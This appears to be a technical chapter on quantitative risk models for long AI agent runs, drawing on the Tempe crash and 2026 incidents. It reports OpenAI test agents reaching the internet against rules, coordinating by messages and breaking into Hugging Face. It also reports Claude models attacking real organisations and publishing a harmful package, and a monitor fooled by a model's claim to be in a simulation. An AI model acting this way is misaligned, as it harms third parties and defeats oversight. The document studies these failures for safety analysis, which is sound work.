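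*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, treats the assumption that errors compound independently as a useful baseline, not an established law. It also describes outcomes that split into two groups instead of declining smoothly. In a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. The collapses showed no clear link to the agent's memory filling up. A single failure rate cannot represent this pattern, so a risk model needs a state that the agent can enter by mistake and may not leave.

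### Clean, contaminated, failed

The smallest model with such a state has three states, and Wang and colleagues give it in an appendix. A clean agent has no uncorrected error, a contaminated agent is working with one, and a failed run has ended. Suppose that at each step a clean agent makes an error with probability 0.03, and a contaminated agent fails with probability 0.05 and recovers with probability r.

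| From | To clean | To contaminated | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 0.95 − r | 0.05 |

Each error starts a race between recovery and failure, like the race between repair and failure in the emergency power supply:

P(an error ends in failure) = 0.05 / (0.05 + r)

| Recovery per step, r | Errors that end in failure | Survival at 100 steps | Average steps to failure |
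|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 per cent | 0.11 | 53 |
| 0.05 | 50 per cent | 0.31 | 87 |
| 0.10 | 33 per cent | 0.44 | 120 |
| 0.25 | 17 per cent | 0.64 | 220 |
| 0.50 | 9 per cent | 0.77 | 387 |

Increasing recovery (r) from 0 to 0.25 raises the probability of survival at 100 steps from about 0.1 to 0.6, even though the agent errs just as often. The first increases in r help the most. But recovery only slows the decline in survival, and at 1,000 steps an agent with r = 0.25 survives with probability 0.01.

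The hazard rate in this model starts at zero, because the agent starts without errors and has to make one before it can fail. It then rises to a constant level and never falls. Recovery of this kind therefore cannot explain a Weibull k below 1, which means a falling hazard rate, so the mixture of easy and hard tasks is a more likely explanation for METR's curves.

The timing of recovery matters as much as its rate. Suppose the agent has a 0.25 chance of recovering on the first step after an error, but only 0.02 on each later step, because by then it has built other work on the mistake. Survival at 100 steps drops from 0.64 to 0.28. A Markov chain can represent this by splitting the "contaminated" state into "just contaminated" and "contaminated for longer".

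Success rates alone are not enough to determine r. A second agent that makes about a fifth as many errors, 0.0057 per step, and never recovers also has a 0.64 chance of surviving 100 steps. The two agents' logs would look very different, because the first makes at least one error in 95 per cent of 100-step runs if nothing ends them early, and the second in 44 per cent. Only the second would gain much from better recovery.

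Estimating r requires runs, including successful ones, in which someone has labeled every step as clean or contaminated. The estimate is the number of recoveries divided by the number of contaminated steps. Existing figures don't measure r. Wang and colleagues' records leave out most successful recoveries by design, and Zhao and colleagues' response rates count any reaction to an error signal, whether or not the agent recovered. Any value of r in a risk model of agents is therefore still an assumption.

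### Fitting a Markov chain to recorded runs

Marking every step by hand is slow. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that builds a Markov chain from recorded runs automatically. The chain has two final states, success and failure, and the program constructs the rest in five stages:

1. Describe each step by a list of numbers, for example for the type of tool, whether the step is a retry, and any error code. A language model's numerical summary of the agent's reasoning can serve instead.
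2. Group similar steps into clusters, choosing the number of clusters that separates the steps best. Each cluster becomes a state, such as "plan", "tool call" or "retry".
3. Count how often each state leads to each other state, to success and to failure, and turn the counts into probabilities.
4. Test whether one step of memory is enough. The program compares the chain with a version in which the next state depends on the last two states, and penalises that version for its extra parameters.
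5. Compare the number of steps that successful runs took with the number that the chain predicts. If either test fails, the program rejects the chain.

Stage 3 adds one to every count, so that a move nobody has observed still gets a small probability. With m clusters, the estimate is:

P(from i to j) = (observed moves from i to j + 1) / (all observed moves from i + m + 2)

Adding one to each count is sensible for common moves but can distort the probabilities of rare ones. With five clusters and 20 observed moves out of a state, a failure that never occurred gets a probability of 1/27, or about 0.037, per visit. Estimating the probability of rare accidents takes many more observations, or the result will mostly reflect the added counts.

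If Q contains the probabilities of moving between the states that are not final, u the probabilities of succeeding from each, and s the starting state, the chance of success within d steps is:

R(d) = s · (I − Qᵈ) · (I − Q)⁻¹ · u

The matrix (I − Q)⁻¹ gives the average number of visits to each state before the run ends. For the three-state model with r = 0.25, it gives 200 clean steps and 20 contaminated ones, which add up to the 220 in the table. Without recovery, it gives 33 clean steps and 20 contaminated ones. Recovery adds only clean steps on average, because a contaminated agent fails at the same rate per step with or without it.

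In the program's main test, the researchers generated 400 runs for each of seven agent designs, fitted a chain to half of them and compared it with the other half. The predicted and observed success curves never differed by more than 0.053, and every chain passed the comparison of finishing times. But the runs were synthetic, drawn from a Markov chain with some noise added, so the condition that makes the method valid held by construction. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* acknowledges this and leaves raw runs from agent benchmarks to later work, because those still need stable descriptions of each step. The result shows that the program can recover a Markov chain when one underlies the data, but not whether real agents behave like one.

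Another of its experiments used 15 sets of runs in which each step depended on the previous two. Comparing finishing times rejected none of the chains that were too simple for these runs, while the memory test rejected all of them. A model can therefore predict how long agents take and still be wrong about how each step depends on earlier ones.

Even the memory test can miss contamination. If clean and contaminated steps look the same in the logs, the program puts them all in one cluster called "working". The previous state is then always "working" too, so a second step of memory adds nothing and the chain passes the test. Without recovery, this one-state chain would have a constant failure probability of 1/53 per step and would predict that 17 per cent of runs fail within ten steps, when the true figure is about 5 per cent. Comparing finishing times might not catch the error. A better remedy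 is to record something that distinguishes the two states, such as whether the agent's latest claim agrees with the files.

Repeated attempts can reveal that tasks differ in difficulty. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability R, then k attempts all succeed with probability Rᵏ. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that hidden differences between tasks can only raise this figure, and suggests treating the excess as a warning sign. GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks would trigger the warning, because the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, compared with the 1.6 per cent expected from Rᵏ. In that case, using a separate chain for each group of tasks would be safer than using one chain for all.

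### What fits in a dynamic fault tree

Several features of long runs fit in a fault tree, some of them without any dynamic gate.

| Feature of a long run | Suitable model |
|---|---|
| Independent errors at each step | OR gate |
| Constant hazard rate | One basic event |
| Easy and hard tasks | One tree for each group, then a weighted average |
| An error that has to come before the damage | Sequence enforcer |
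| A hazard rate that falls or rises over time | Basic event with a Weibull distribution, solved by simulation |
| Repeated errors and recoveries | Repairable tree, or a BDMP with a three-state leaf |
| Recovery that becomes harder with time | Markov chain with extra states |
| Errors that depend on what the agent wrote earlier | Model whose state includes the agent's memory |

Without recovery, the sequence enforcer matches the three-state model exactly. With continuous rates of 0.03 and 0.05 per step, it gives a survival probability of 0.11 at 100 steps, the same as the chain. An ordinary dynamic fault tree can't model recovery, because each of its basic events can happen only once.

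Adding states lets a Markov chain cover many more cases, but state-space explosion makes it impractical to give every combination of beliefs an agent might hold its own state. A model of the case in the table's last row therefore has to replace the agent's full memory with a few measured quantities, just as level and temperature describe the heated tank.

An analyst can include the agent's failure as a basic event in a fault tree, alongside failures of the network, the backups and the permissions. A fitted chain can then supply the probability that the agent has failed by a given time. Storm makes the same replacement when it solves a module separately, and the same condition applies here, that the agent's failures must share no cause with the rest of the tree. A monitor that runs on the same language model as the agent breaks that condition, so the agent and the monitor have to go into one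 chain.

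## Whether human detection comes before harm, in the 2018 Tempe crash and the 2026 agent incidents

In the three-state model, an agent recovers from an error by itself or not at all. A person can also step in, for example an administrator who notices a wrong deletion and restores the folder before the last backup expires. The outcome then depends on two random times, both counted from the error. H is the time until the harm, and D is the time until someone has noticed the error and their response has taken effect. If f(t) is the probability density of H, the harm comes first with probability:

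P(H < D) = ∫₀^∞ f(t) · P(D > t) dt

The factor P(D > t) is a nonrecovery curve for human intervention, the probability that nobody has stopped the error by time t.

### The same averages with different odds

Suppose harm takes 10 minutes on average and detection takes 5. If both times are exponentially distributed, harm comes first with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1/3. If harm always takes exactly 10 minutes and detection time is still exponential, harm comes first with probability e^(−10/5) = 0.135, the chance that detection takes longer than 10 minutes. If both times are fixed, harm never comes first.

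| Time to harm | Time to detection | Harm first, with averages of 10 and 5 minutes | Harm first, with averages of 5 and 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Exponential | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Fixed | Exponential | 0.135 | 0.607 |
| Exponential | Fixed | 0.393 | 0.865 |
| Fixed | Fixed | 0 | 1 |

Analysts often assume that times are exponentially distributed because they then need only an average. This assumption can badly overstate or understate the probability that harm comes before detection. An exponential time to harm with an average of 10 minutes puts almost 10 per cent of the harms in the first minute, even if the agent could not finish that soon. To keep the probability of harm below 1 per cent, detection would have to be 99 times as fast as the harm on average. If the time to harm is fixed and only the detection time is exponential, 4.6 times as fast is enough. When detection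 is slower than harm on average, the exponential model can be too optimistic. In the last column, it gives people a one-in-three chance of detecting the problem before harm occurs, although they would always be too late if both times were fixed.

Most harms fall between these extremes because an agent has to complete several steps first. Suppose the harm needs k stages, each exponential with an average of 10/k minutes. The agent finishes any one stage before detection with probability k/(k + 2), so:

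P(harm first) = (k/(k + 2))ᵏ

This probability is 0.333 for one stage, 0.250 for two, 0.186 for five and 0.162 for ten. As k grows, it approaches 0.135 and can't go lower while detection remains exponential. If detection also has ten equal stages, such as reading an alert, opening the log and finding the right process, the probability falls to 0.065.

### The race drawn as a tree

In a dynamic fault tree, the race between harm and intervention is a priority-OR gate, with the harm as the left input and the completed intervention as the right. Sequence enforcers start the timing of both at the error, since otherwise the model would let a person stop an error that had not happened yet. A cold-spare gate with k parts can represent the k stages, because each part can fail only after the one before it has failed. Storm can then solve the tree exactly, using constant rates.

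A dynamic event tree simulates the harm as it unfolds and branches whenever someone might notice. If the harm takes exactly 10 minutes and the tree branches every 2 minutes, the person notices in each interval with probability 1 − e^(−0.4) = 0.33. The branch in which nobody notices has probability 0.67⁵ = 0.135, the same as before. The tree is more useful when the chance of noticing changes during the run. If the person is away for the first 6 minutes, only two intervals remain and the probability of harm rises to 0.67² = 0.45.

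The fault tree needs the full distributions of the time to detection and the time to harm, estimated from incidents with a recorded start. The data must include errors that nobody caught, since leaving them out makes detection look faster than it is. The event tree needs a simulator of the harm and the probability that a person notices in each interval, given what they can see at that moment. Few public records of AI failures contain what either tree needs, but investigators have reconstructed the fatal Tempe crash to a fraction of a second.

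### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

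| Time | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds before impact | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detects the pedestrian and labels her a vehicle | Looks down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The label changes between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looks down |
| 1.2 seconds | The system registers an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks down |
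| About 1 second | The delay continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | The delay ends and an alert sounds | Looks at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Hands over control | Starts to steer |
| 0.7 seconds after impact | – | Brakes |

The system detected the pedestrian early but did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out where she was heading. Uber had added the one-second delay before braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

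Tempe police calculated that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it needed about 22 metres to stop from 44.6 mph. At 44.6 mph the car covered that distance in about 1.1 seconds, so braking had to begin at least that long before impact to stop short of the pedestrian. The alert sounded 0.9 seconds too late. Even if the operator had braked fully at the instant of the alert, the car would have lost only about 4 mph before impact.

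Modelling the delay as exponential would also add a chance of escape that did not exist. The system registered the emergency about a tenth of a second before the last moment when full braking would have been useful. An exponential delay averaging one second would end within that tenth of a second in about 10 per cent of cases. The real delay always lasted one second, so it never ended in time.

Earlier in the trip, the operator had taken control 3 seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging. Responding at that speed, she would have needed an alert about 4.1 seconds before impact. This suggests how much warning the design should have allowed for, although one response to a routine alert is not enough to estimate how quickly people react in an emergency. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019).

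The car's original equipment might have prevented the death without any human response, but Uber's system switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic brakes whenever it was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with these systems on, using 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have engaged 1.4 seconds before impact. With no reaction from the driver, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic. The set of simulated variations is close to a dynamic event tree, except that the variations have no probabilities.

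### How long people look away

The operator spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down towards the console, where she had put her phone. A driver who looks down for half a second can still see a hazard in time. To miss this one completely, she had to look away for the whole 4.5 seconds between the first radar detection and the last useful moment to brake. A static tree might use 0.34 as the probability that the operator is not watching, which leaves out how long each glance lasts.

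The NTSB counted 23 downward glances in the last three minutes or so, seven of which lasted at least 3 seconds. An exponential distribution with an average of 2.5 seconds fits that count, and gives:

P(looking away throughout) = 0.34 × e^(−4.5/2.5) = 0.056

If the same 34 per cent consisted of glances averaging one second, the probability would be 0.004. An analysis of human attention therefore needs the lengths of the lapses as well as their total. The exponential distribution does not fit the longest lapses. Earlier in the trip, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, and the fitted distribution would produce a glance that long in fewer than one trip in a hundred.

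Attention also depends on how reliable the machine has been. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and the NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. A system that fails less often may therefore get a slower human response when it does fail, and a model that treats H and D as independent omits this effect.

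Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. If two observers were each as distracted as this operator and looked away independently, the probability that both looked away throughout would be 0.056² ≈ 0.003. The benefit of a second observer would be smaller if each relied on the other to watch.

### OpenAI had alarms before the harm

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The date the attack ended comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

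| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to the tests, but on-call staff advise that they need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage, and OpenAI takes the affected service offline |
| 7 July | Tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
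| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts to stop the tests |
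| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The first alert came two weeks before the first harm to Hugging Face, so detection would have come before harm if D ended when an alarm sounded. Harm came first because staff let the tests continue and the later repair did not last. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. When it responded to the outage in July, the leaders of incident response did not know about the agents' messages or their significance, although a team had seen such messages in May.

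A model therefore needs a separate event for whether anyone acts on an alarm. If staff dismiss half of all alarms in the example with averages of 10 and 5 minutes, the probability of harm rises from 1/3 to 1 − 0.5 × 2/3 = 2/3, and faster alarms cannot bring it below 1/2.

Once OpenAI decided to stop the tests on 19 July, it acted fairly quickly. Responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Agents had reached the internet on 8 July, more than 76 hours before they obtained anything from Hugging Face. If an alarm had been raised then, the same response time would have let responders begin stopping the runs about 71 hours before the agents obtained anything. Even an alarm at the first loss of data on 11 July could have led to a stop nearly six hours before agents ran commands on Hugging Face's systems.

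No alarm alerted OpenAI to the attack while it was happening. The alert on 19 July concerned different activity, on OpenAI's own systems, and came almost six days after the attack had ended. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

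The response on 19 July was also too slow to prevent some of the harm to OpenAI. Agents gained further access to its systems at 14:43, 15:59 and 16:48, between the alert and the first steps to stop them. A dynamic event tree could have a separate outcome for each of these times, so an analyst could calculate how much harm a faster response would prevent. A fault tree with one top event called "harm" would count stopping the agents at 13:00 and stopping them at 17:00 as the same failure.

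Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on a Thursday, dates the discovery only to "earlier this week" and gives no time of day, so detection time cannot be separated from response time. The attack took place largely over a weekend. noze reports that several security tools produced signals, but that the alert was given too low a severity. The security vendor Anzenna adds that it never triggered a call to on-call staff. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

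The independent evidence covers the agents much better than the people. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the attack for METR and Redwood Research from more than a thousand agent transcripts. OpenAI's investigation process was outside their scope, so OpenAI is the only source for the times of its alerts and decisions. They found that many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. They suspect that an external process killed the runs, but could not establish why. A model that counted this stop as a successful human response would overstate how well detection worked.

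### Anthropic found its incidents months later

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests. A later assessment by Anthropic added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed.

| Stage | First three incidents | Fourth incident |
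|---|---|---|
| Start | Earliest in April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Detection | 23 to 24 July | August |
| Containment | Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July | Runs had ended |
| Notice to those affected | From 27 July | No date given |
| Disclosure | 30 July | September |

Detection took about three months for the earliest of the first three incidents and about seven for the fourth. Neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it first reached had noticed anything before the search. Anthropic gives no clock times for when the break-ins began, so we can't use these incidents to estimate the hours or minutes needed to model the race between detection and harm. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a daily review of the records would have come too late for some of them.

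A constant detection rate would describe these delays poorly. For months nobody was looking, so the chance of discovery was close to zero. Then Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents within two days. The fourth surfaced only when staff were assembling records for METR. A better model would combine a random time until somebody starts a search with a probability that the search finds the incident.

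In one incident, a Claude model published a harmful software package, and the public registry's automatic security system removed it after about an hour, much sooner than humans responded. By then, 15 systems had run the package. One of the monitors that Anthropic tested afterwards read the models' reasoning after each run. It would have missed this incident however soon it ran, because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

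### One reviewer and hundreds of agents

Detection slows down when alarms arrive faster than people can handle them. Suppose a reviewer needs 5 minutes per alarm on average and takes alarms in order of arrival. If alarms arrive at random and handling times are exponential, the total time from alarm to response is exponential with average:

average response time = 1 / (handling rate − arrival rate)

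The reviewer can handle 12 alarms an hour. If 9 arrive each hour, the average response takes 1/(12 − 9) of an hour, or 20 minutes, even though each alarm needs only 5 minutes of work. For a harm that takes exactly 10 minutes, the probability that it occurs before the reviewer finishes responding rises from 0.135 to 0.61. False alarms therefore delay responses to real ones, even if the reviewer correctly dismisses every false alarm.

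A reviewer who worked this way could not have kept up with the July attack. Wijk and colleagues counted 1,188 messages between agents in the first three hours of their main message board. At 5 minutes each, reading them would take 99 hours. Hugging Face used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days. But that analysis came after the break-in, and even a fast analysis can't help until an alert prompts someone to start it.

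Many agents can also reach the harm sooner than one. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, whereas each of Anthropic's incidents involved agents working alone. The effect of adding agents depends on whether they share their progress. Suppose the harm requires ten stages, which one agent completes in 10 minutes on average, and the time to detection is exponentially distributed with a mean of 5 minutes.

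| Agents | Probability that harm comes first |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.16 |
| 100 agents in isolation | 0.47 |
| 100 agents that share every finished stage | 0.98 |

Isolated agents gain only from the chance that one of them is lucky, because even the fastest has to complete all ten stages itself. When agents share their results, the first to finish a stage finishes it for everyone. This assumes perfect sharing, but real agents duplicate work and misunderstand each other. Still, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

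More agents may also be easier to notice. The outage that led to OpenAI's second alert happened because so many agents were using the same service. In the example, however, detection would have to be 100 times faster to bring the risk for 100 sharing agents back to 0.16. The average time from error to effective response would then be 3 seconds. The Tempe operator took that long to respond to a single routine alert, so the stop would have to be automatic.

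## Branching an AI agent's run in a test environment

An automatic stop has to act at a particular point in an agent's run, and a dynamic event tree could show which points matter most. For the heated tank, the program saved the tank's state whenever a branching rule applied and then followed each outcome from there. To do the same with an agent, the analyst needs an environment that can save its state and restart from it, a finite set of branches at each split, and a probability for each branch.

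An agent is easier to study than a power plant in one respect. Because it is a program, the analyst can run the agent itself from the saved point as often as the budget allows and count how often each outcome occurs. Nobody can put a real reactor through the same accident a thousand times, so a reactor analyst has to rely on a model of the reactor and on failure rates from elsewhere.

### Saving and restarting a run

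An agent's context, the text it reads before each step, is easy to copy, but the files, running programs and databases in its environment are harder. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives the example of an agent that works in Python with an open connection to a database. If the analyst copies only the Python program and its files, both branches write to the same database, and what happens in one can change the other. A correct copy includes the database and everything else the session depends on.

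The time it takes to save a run's state is no longer much of an obstacle. The tool in *Agentic Data Environments* saves a gigabyte of memory and files in 1.46 seconds, so saving all 50 steps of a run would add little more than a minute. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that saves and restores in milliseconds, and it saves while the agent waits for the language model's reply. The system in *SPROUT* (2026) saves the files and the context after every turn, storing only what has changed. It does not save the memory of running programs, so a program running in the background would be lost in a restart.

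Most of these tools exist to train agents or help them search for solutions, so they may not suit a risk analysis. The system in *Planarian* (2026) can roll back files, programs and the state of remote services, but it doesn't roll back the agent's context, so the agent remembers its failed attempts. This helps an agent recover from a mistake, but it would be an error in an event tree because the agent would start the second branch knowing what happened in the first.

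*Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) checks its copies by comparing what the agent sees and how the task scores before and after a restart. It warns that these checks don't prove the two states are identical, particularly when outside services are involved. Also, no tool can take back an e-mail once a real person has read it. In practice, analysts therefore have to build the tree in a test environment with simulated services and people.

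### Counting what the agent does next

Anthropic used reruns of this kind to investigate the break-ins by Claude models. In one incident, an internal research model was attacking another organisation's systems, recognised the name of a real company at action 1,238, and stopped. Anthropic restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, and it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of the reruns. The original record alone might therefore mislead a reader about how reliably the model stops after recognising a real company.

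If q is the true probability of a branch, n reruns estimate it with a standard error of:

standard error = √(q(1 − q)/n)

With 200 reruns, an estimated branch probability of q = 0.055 has a standard error of 0.016, which is good enough for most purposes. Rare branches need more reruns, because a branch that never appears in 300 could still have a probability of 1 per cent.

The 5.5 per cent covers only ten actions, and the share for a longer run depends on whether the decisions to stop are independent. If every further ten actions had the same 5.5 per cent chance of stopping the run, 43 per cent of runs would have stopped after 100 actions and 94 per cent after 500. If instead a few runs stop early and the others never do, the share stays at 5.5 per cent. Anthropic was unsure which is more likely. An analyst could use a tree to find out, by saving the runs that did not stop and rerunning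 the model from there. The second batch would stop about as often as the first if the decisions are independent, and hardly ever if they are not.

### Three options at each of 50 steps

An agent with three options at each of 50 steps has 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible paths. At a billion runs a second, following them all would take 23 million years. Real runs can be much longer. Two that Anthropic investigated had around 2,000 actions each. An agent also has far more than three options at each step, because its next action is a piece of text.

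One remedy is to group actions by meaning. Suppose 100 reruns from the same point produce 100 different commands. A grader, usually another language model, sorts them into "deletes the folder", "looks inside first" and "asks the user", and the share of commands in each group estimates its probability. This makes the number of branches finite, but the tree still grows too fast, because even two groups per step give about 10¹⁵ paths over 50 steps. The analyst therefore also has to merge paths that arrive at the same situation, as cell-to-cell mapping does for the tank. With three situations at each of 50 steps, there are only 150 nodes.

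Merging branches assumes that the route to a situation has no effect on what follows, but Anthropic's reruns show that this assumption can fail badly. The researchers reminded Claude Mythos 5, the model that published a harmful software package, that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but in 40 per cent when three turns of its own work came after the reminder. A tree with a single state called "reminded of the scope" would combine these two cases.

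The grouping must account for the agent's reasoning as well as its commands, because two branches with identical commands can have opposite outcomes. In the research model's run, Anthropic inserted a sentence into the reasoning at the point where the model had originally stopped. The model stopped in every rerun when the sentence stated that the situation was real, and in none when it stated that the internet was simulated. The grader is another source of error, and Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates from a single grader.

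Another remedy is to branch only at consequential actions and let the agent run normally in between. If five of the 50 steps are consequential, three options at each give 243 paths. *SPROUT* does something similar in training. When every first attempt at a task has failed, the model reads the failures and selects the turns from which to try again. It also writes the opening turn of each new branch. A risk analysis could not copy that step, because a branch written this way has no measured probability.

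It is hard to know which actions are consequential. Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package at around action 67 and published it at around action 1,400. A rule that split the run just before a harmful command would start the tree more than 1,300 actions too late. It would also miss a change in the model's answers about real-world effects. When Anthropic paused the run shortly after the commitment and asked about such effects, up to 88 per cent of the answers acknowledged that they were possible, but almost none did by the time of publication.

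Latent errors are even harder to catch with a rule for where to split the run. The coding agent that built a website in the wrong folder made its mistake at step 2, in a routine command that no rule would have picked out. An analyst could add some splits at random steps to estimate how much the rule misses.

The third remedy, dropping branches below a probability cutoff, works worse for agents than it did for the tank. With three equally likely options at each step and a cutoff of one in a million, it drops every path by step 13. A better rule is to keep a random tenth of the unlikely branches and count each one ten times. This gives the right total on average, but a few heavily weighted branches can make individual estimates vary widely.

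### Splitting a rare outcome into likelier steps

Plain random sampling avoids the explosion, as it did for the tank, but it estimates rare outcomes poorly. Splitting addresses this by concentrating the sampling on runs that have already come part of the way to the harm. The analyst defines a series of levels that a run must pass to get there. The Mythos 5 incident suggests six: reach the internet, decide to use an outside service, open an account there, publish a package, obtain somebody's credentials, and use them.

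Suppose a run that has reached one level reaches the next with probability 0.1, so that the harm has a probability of one in a million. The procedure is:

1. Start 1,000 runs. About 100 reach the first level, and the program saves each of them at that moment.
2. Start 1,000 new runs from the saved states, about ten from each. About 100 of these reach the second level.
3. Repeat until the sixth level.
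4. Multiply the six shares together to get the probability of the harm.

If N is the number of runs per level and pᵢ the probability of passing level i, the error in the ideal case is:

relative standard error ≈ √[Σ (1 − pᵢ)/(N · pᵢ)] = √[6 × 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1)] = 0.23

That takes 6,000 runs, most of which start partway through. Plain sampling would need about 18 million complete runs for the same accuracy.

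The ideal case assumes that all the states saved at a level are equally likely to lead further. If instead nearly all the harm comes from one in 200 of the states at the first level, a sample of 100 saved states will contain none of them in 61 per cent of attempts. The estimate is then far too low, and the error formula does not reflect this.

Tests on physical systems give reason not to expect too much. *Application of the interacting particle system method to piecewise deterministic Markov processes* (Chraibi, Dutfoy and colleagues, 2019) studies a method related to splitting. The method divides the simulated period into short intervals. After each interval, it copies the runs that look close to failure, abandons many of the others, and corrects the weights. The test systems were a room with two heaters, which fails if the temperature drops below zero (probability 0.000027), and a dam with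 two valves, which fails with probability 0.00011. Each estimate used 100,000 runs.

| Method | Variance for the heated room | Variance for the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1 | 1 |
| Interacting particles | 3.7 | 28 |
| Interacting particles, modified | 0.37 | 3.9 |

The variances are relative to plain sampling, so the standard method made both estimates worse. Heaters and valves seldom fail within a short interval, so nearly all the copies of a promising run do the same thing, and a hundred copies give little more information than one. The modified version forces the copies to differ and corrects the estimate for this. For the heated room, this cut the variance by a factor of 2.7, but the program also took 2.7 times as long, so there was almost no net gain. For the dam, the modified version gave a worse estimate than plain sampling and was almost 12 times slower.

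Copies of an agent should diverge sooner than copies of a heater, because a language model's output is usually partly random. The result for the dam is more worrying. Chraibi and colleagues had tuned the measure of closeness to failure for the room but only guessed it for the dam, and they conclude that the method requires choosing this measure carefully.

Importance sampling did far better on the room with three heaters, where Chraibi and colleagues found in their earlier paper that it was about 7,000 times more efficient than plain sampling. To apply it to an agent, a tester would run an altered version that is more likely to cause harm, then weight each run by its probability under the real agent divided by its probability under the altered one.

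That ratio is a product of one factor per step, so it becomes unstable over a long run. Suppose the logarithms of the factors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. After 50 steps, the weights are so uneven that a million runs are worth about four equally weighted ones. The heated room example avoids this because each run has only a few random events. An analyst could perhaps do the same for an agent by altering its behaviour at only two or three chosen steps.

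### Measuring how close an agent is to harm

Both methods need a score to separate runs that are likely to end in failure from runs that are not. Chraibi and colleagues show that the ideal score is the probability of failure from the present state, which is roughly what the analyst is trying to find out. For a heated room, the temperature and the number of broken heaters are a good substitute, but nobody has an equally good one for agents.

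A splitting program could use a monitor's level of alarm to score runs, but this could lead it to abandon harmful ones. In the incident where an Anthropic monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, so a splitting program using that score would have abandoned the run as harmless. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when the model's reasoning was removed from the record.

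Removing the reasoning does not work in every case, however. In the research model's incident, the same monitor raised an alarm only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm, and it flagged nothing when given only the commands and results.

Counting completed levels is more objective, but the levels describe only one route. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the company's users' data and deleted an account. This run would still have stayed near the bottom of the six levels above, because the model never published a package.

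Chraibi and colleagues warn that if a method favours one type of failure too strongly, the sample may contain none of the others, and the estimated probability and its estimated error will then both be too low. They recommend their method for systems simple enough that the analyst can list the types of failure beforehand. That is a serious objection to using it on agents, whose failures have repeatedly taken routes that nobody had listed. Splitting is probably more useful for estimating the probability of failure by a known route than for showing that no other route exists.

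### Simulators for cars and for agents

Even a perfect tree describes only the environment in which the agent ran. Engineers who study cars have an advantage because cars obey known physical laws and the engineers can check a simulator against a test track. *Identification of Risk Significant Automotive Scenarios Under Hardware Failures* (Hejase, Kurt and colleagues, 2018) describes a search tree built on a detailed model of a 2009 Lincoln. The car approaches a stationary vehicle, and a fault may reduce its braking force to half or a quarter of normal.

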